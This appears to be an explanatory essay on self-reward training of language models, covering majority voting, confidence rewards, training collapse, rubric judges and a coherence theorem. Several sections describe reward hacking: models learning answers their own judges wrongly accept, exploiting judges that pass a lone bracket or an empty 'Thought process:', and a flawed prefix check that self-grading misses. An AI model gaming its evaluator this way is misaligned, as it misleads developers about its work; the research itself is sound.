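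Suppose a model writes the file function in two ways. In 95 percent of attempts it compares whole directory names, but 40 percent of these programs contain an obvious mistake. In the other 5 percent it uses a prefix check, which compares only the first characters of the path. When the model judges its own programs, it catches the obvious mistakes but misses the flaw in the prefix check. It is therefore rewarded 60 percent of the time when it compares whole names and every time it uses the prefix check. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the prefix check by 1.5, more than half of the programs will have the flaw after eight rounds, even though the model is no worse a judge than before.

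When a model uses the same parameters to write and grade answers, training it to write differently also changes how it grades. Keeping the judge fixed prevents this, but a judge that doesn't improve eventually stops giving useful feedback and makes reward hacking more likely, according to the work on Meta-Rewarding described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Meta-Rewarding also has the model grade its own gradings and trains it on the results.

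### Early gains

In the 2024 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the model trained on human-written examples won 9.94 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. It won 15.38 percent after one round of training on its own verdicts and 20.44 percent after two. GPT-4 picked the winners, so these figures measure another model's approval.

Mathematics allows a direct test of correctness. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote over 32 attempts at each problem. At its peak, the model's average accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems was about double its accuracy before training. With two of the three training sets, self-reward did as well as training on correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, self-reward reached about 75 percent of the final performance that correct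 answers gave.

Rewards for confidence also did well early on, as Zhao, Kang and colleagues had found with self-certainty. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examined what such a reward changes. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, and rewarded answers to which the model gave high probability. Training corrected two of the model's answers and made one correct answer wrong. On the other 22 problems, it only raised the probability of the answer the model already favoured.

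Rubrics extend self-reward to tasks without a single right answer. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model in training graded its own answers on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and improved on the hard tasks. The experiments covered only that benchmark, and experts had prepared the criteria the model applied. When models write the criteria themselves, they tend to stress general qualities such as clarity and relevance and to neglect the knowledge a task requires, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

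Fixed criteria also stop distinguishing good answers from bad ones once every answer meets them. *RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026) adapted the criteria during training to penalise flaws seen in the model's answers. Across three types of video, this scored 3.82 points higher on average than fixed criteria. The gain shows the benefit of updating the criteria, but it doesn't show whether a model can grade itself.

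### Later collapse

On DAPO, the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then got much worse, while a model trained on correct answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the self-reward jumped, because the model had started to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. The self-reward measures how often the model's answers to a problem match each other, so a model that always gives the same answer earns the full reward on every problem.

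Voting can also entrench a mistake on a single problem. Let p be the probability of the most common answer. He and colleagues show that a complete update would raise it to

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model. In the earlier example, 30 of 64 attempts gave the wrong answer, 12. With β at 1, the probability of 12 would rise from 47 percent to 71 percent, then to 87 and 95. Real updates are smaller, but He and colleagues prove that they lead to the same place as long as the most common answer stays the same. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result.

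Encouraging the model to try more varied answers doesn't fully solve this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration that treats all answers alike doesn't change their ranking by probability. The correct answer may still appear among the samples, but it can't become more probable than a wrong majority answer.

He et al. tested majority voting and four confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Nearly all the settings they tried eventually made the model worse, and training with even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the DAPO dataset. Rewarding the product of all token probabilities made the model's answers too brief, because each extra token lowers the product. Rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetitive text. The model declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

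*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after models collapsed in mathematics, those trained on confidence also got worse at programming and general knowledge, while those trained by voting mostly did not. The models trained by voting may have learned only to put a consistent wrong answer in the final box, with their reasoning largely intact.

He and colleagues found that training collapsed within 600 steps on datasets of 512 or more problems, but not on datasets of 128 or fewer. With few problems, a model soon settles on an answer to each one, and once all its attempts agree, there is little left to reinforce. Self-reward may therefore work better for briefly adapting a model to a particular set of questions than for large-scale training.

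Developers can also stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found the peak using correct answers to 1 percent of the DAPO problems. Without any correct answers, they delayed the collapse by training only on the third of the problems where the votes agreed most. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that safeguards for voting reduce the tendency to confirm wrong answers, but that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

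### Judges that accept wrong answers

A model that grades answers individually can learn to write errors that it finds convincing, although it can't raise its reward just by agreeing with itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school math problems from GSM8K and judge its own answers without an answer key. Self-training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72 to 94 percent, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent.

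The low accuracy was deliberate, because Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When it could write out its reasoning, it was right about 84 percent of the time before self-training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy afterwards was only about 9 points. A simple identity explains the difference. If a is the share of answers that are correct, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and M the share of correct answers it rejects, then

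share accepted − share correct = (1 − a) × F − a × M

The gap can reach 80 points when a model is 20 percent accurate, but no more than 16 when it is 84 percent accurate. The gap can therefore be largest when a model judges itself on tasks it usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where developers most need a training signal.

Zhou also had other models judge the same answers, to see whether only the model's own judge had been fooled:

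| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The model's own judge had the largest rise, followed by larger models from the same family. This is some evidence that a model learns errors that its own judge is especially prone to. But Gemma was more lenient than the model's own judge both before and after training, so a judge from another family isn't necessarily stricter. A model can also be strict with its own answers. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13 percent of its own wrong answers. Requiring several judges to agree helped, but they made so many of the same mistakes that they still accepted more than half of the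 wrong answers.

Training changed the answers more than it changed the judge. When Zhou showed the original judge wrong answers from before and after training, it accepted 65 percent of the earlier ones and 89 percent of the later ones. The newly accepted answers were tidy and somewhat shorter, but their arithmetic was wrong. When the same training method rewarded correct answers instead, the gap barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

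Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading helped most. When the judge was only told to recompute the problem, it still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. Committing first lowered this to 1.2 percent. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. However, the judge in this experiment could solve about 93 percent of the problems that the model had got wrong, an unusually large advantage. Before seeing the code for the file function, the judge could list the paths that the function must refuse, but it would still miss the hole if it didn't think of /safedir_old.

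Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested separate AI judges that compare an answer with a known solution. Several often accepted answers with almost no content: a lone bracket, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. They then added such answers to a model's fine-tuning data and trained it with reinforcement learning. The first trick the model learned to exploit was usually one that it already produced fairly often and the judge often accepted. It learned to exploit these tricks only on hard problems, where an accepted trick may be the only attempt in its group to earn a reward.

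*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that reward models trained on human preferences are also well known to be exploitable. Developers who replace human approval with the model's own verdicts still have that problem, and they lose the separation between the model that writes and the model that judges.

### When judging is easier than producing

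One explanation for the early gains is that models can often judge an answer more reliably than they can produce one. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed grid. If a model has the same advantage, its verdicts contain information that its typical answers lack, and training can use that information to improve the answers.

Majority voting has a related advantage. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), PaLM 540B got 56.5 percent of GSM8K problems right with single attempts and 74.4 percent when the most common answer from 40 attempts was used. Training a model on the majority answers can teach it to reach the better answer in one attempt. Once every attempt agrees, the majority answer is the same as any single attempt, so training on it can't improve the model further.

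He and colleagues looked for a task where checking stays easy. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution may take a long search, but checking one takes only arithmetic. Two Qwen3 base models improved much more when rewarded by their own verdicts on their solutions than when rewarded for confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the models began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the smaller model that could already follow instructions went from just over 60 percent accuracy to more than 80.

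It is less clear that checking the file function is easier than writing it. A model asked to look for faults may catch one it would have made itself, as McAleese and colleagues' study of AI critics suggests. But to spot this hole, the judge has to realise that another directory's name can begin with "/safedir", and a model that realised this while writing the code would probably have avoided the hole.

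Better judging can't explain all of the gains. He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong, and its accuracy on separate competition problems still rose. So higher test scores don't show that a model's verdicts on its training problems were right. Becoming more decisive may help a model on problems where it already leans towards the correct answer, even if it learned to be decisive from wrong answers.

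### Coherence as a regularizer

Qiu and colleagues explain the gains as regularization, which means penalising complicated or improbable explanations so that a learner doesn't fit accidents in its data. Their main theorem concerns a learner with N known labels and many more questions without labels. It chooses the complete set of answers with the highest value of

share of known labels matched − √[(−2 log₂ P(answers) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

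P is the probability that a starting model assigns to the whole set, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Answers that fit together well under the starting model are more probable and so incur a smaller penalty, which is how knowledge from pretraining can replace some labels.

The theorem identifies the best starting model for this purpose. Let D be the distribution from which the correct sets of answers come. The guaranteed accuracy is highest when P is as close as possible to D, as measured by

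KL(D ‖ P) = Σ D(answers) × log₂[D(answers) / P(answers)]

This is zero when P matches D exactly and grows as P gives less probability to answers that are likely under D. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained language model is the natural choice because it has learned from the largest available sample.

The proof assumes that the known labels are a random sample of the questions. It also assumes that the order in which the model sees the answers doesn't affect their joint probability, which is only roughly true of language models. The most demanding assumption is that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the typical value of −log₂ P, so the theorem describes only extremely unlucky outcomes. This makes the guarantee weak, because it subtracts

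√[2 log₂(1/δ) / N]

from the accuracy. Suppose the model gives a typical correct set a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, and log₂(1/δ) is ten times larger than 50. With 2,000 known labels, this deduction alone is 71 percentage points. It takes 200,000 labels to reduce it to 7.

Qiu and colleagues note that the method with the best guaranteed minimum isn't necessarily the best in ordinary cases, and that they haven't compared coherence with other regularizers. The theorem also requires some known labels, which self-reward training doesn't use.

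### Errors that people share

The step from D to a pretrained model matters most for whether a model's knowledge can replace human approval. D produces correct answers, but a language model learns from what people wrote. If people generally believe something false and have built explanations around it, the false answers fit the corpus and one another better than the true ones.

Known labels can overcome this only if they are correct and there are enough of them. Suppose two sets of answers differ only on matters where people share an error, and the model gives the mistaken set a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and the correct set 2⁻⁷⁰. With 2,000 known labels and δ at 0.05, the formula ranks the correct set higher only if it matches at least 57 more labels than the mistaken set does. If the people who supplied the labels share the error, the correct set will match fewer. With no labels, selecting for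 coherence yields the mistaken set.

Qiu and colleagues reply that people have overcome many of their shared errors by looking for contradictions. They cite special relativity, which arose from a conflict between the fixed speed of light and the accepted account of motion, and the rejection of slavery because it conflicted with principles of human rights. A model that compared everything it had read might find contradictions that no person has noticed. But Qiu and colleagues describe false ideologies as failing against new observations, and a model that only rereads its corpus gets no new observations. For example, if nobody has written about a certain kind of security hole, code that contains it contradicts nothing in the corpus.

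### Whether the judge only returns approval

Critics can also object that self-reward is circular. Developers usually train a model to judge well by using human preferences. If the model learned from those preferences to overlook prefix checks, its verdicts will reward the same mistake, even though no human is rating the answers. Yuan and colleagues' method is open to this objection because they used human rankings both to select the judge's training examples and to measure its improvement.

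Defenders reply that a judge can be anchored to something that approval hasn't shaped, such as a base model. There is good evidence that a fixed anchor limits drift. When Shafayat and colleagues used the model's majority answers from before self-training as permanent labels, training was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise its answers using its own earlier answers as examples, and found that collapse was less common when half of the new answers were drawn from the original prompt. But such an anchor also preserves the starting model's mistakes.

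Other results count against using a base model as a judge that keeps learning. The base models were less dependable judges than related models with further training, though they may have been freer of raters' habits. With majority voting, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy fell to almost zero by step 200, while a related model with further training in reasoning stayed above 80 percent. The Llama 3.1 8B base model failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version lasted longer. On Countdown, the smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-following version succeeded with both.

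None of these experiments tested the circularity objection directly, because they used mathematics problems rather than cases that human raters get wrong. Qiu and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models came closer, but it relied on people's votes to measure truthfulness.

A model's grading criteria can also be based on text from outside the model. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026), a model writes its criteria from a piece of knowledge and a reference answer. The criteria then depend on something other than the model's opinion of its own work, though they will repeat any error in the source.

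Written principles give developers more control over what the judge looks for. Bai and colleagues' assistants became less evasive, which is evidence that principles can override raters' preference for evasive answers, but the researchers already knew about that preference. Developers wouldn't write a principle about prefix checks unless they knew that reviewers miss them. A broader principle, such as preferring code that does what the user needs, would cover prefix checks only if the judge didn't take it to mean code that a reviewer would accept.
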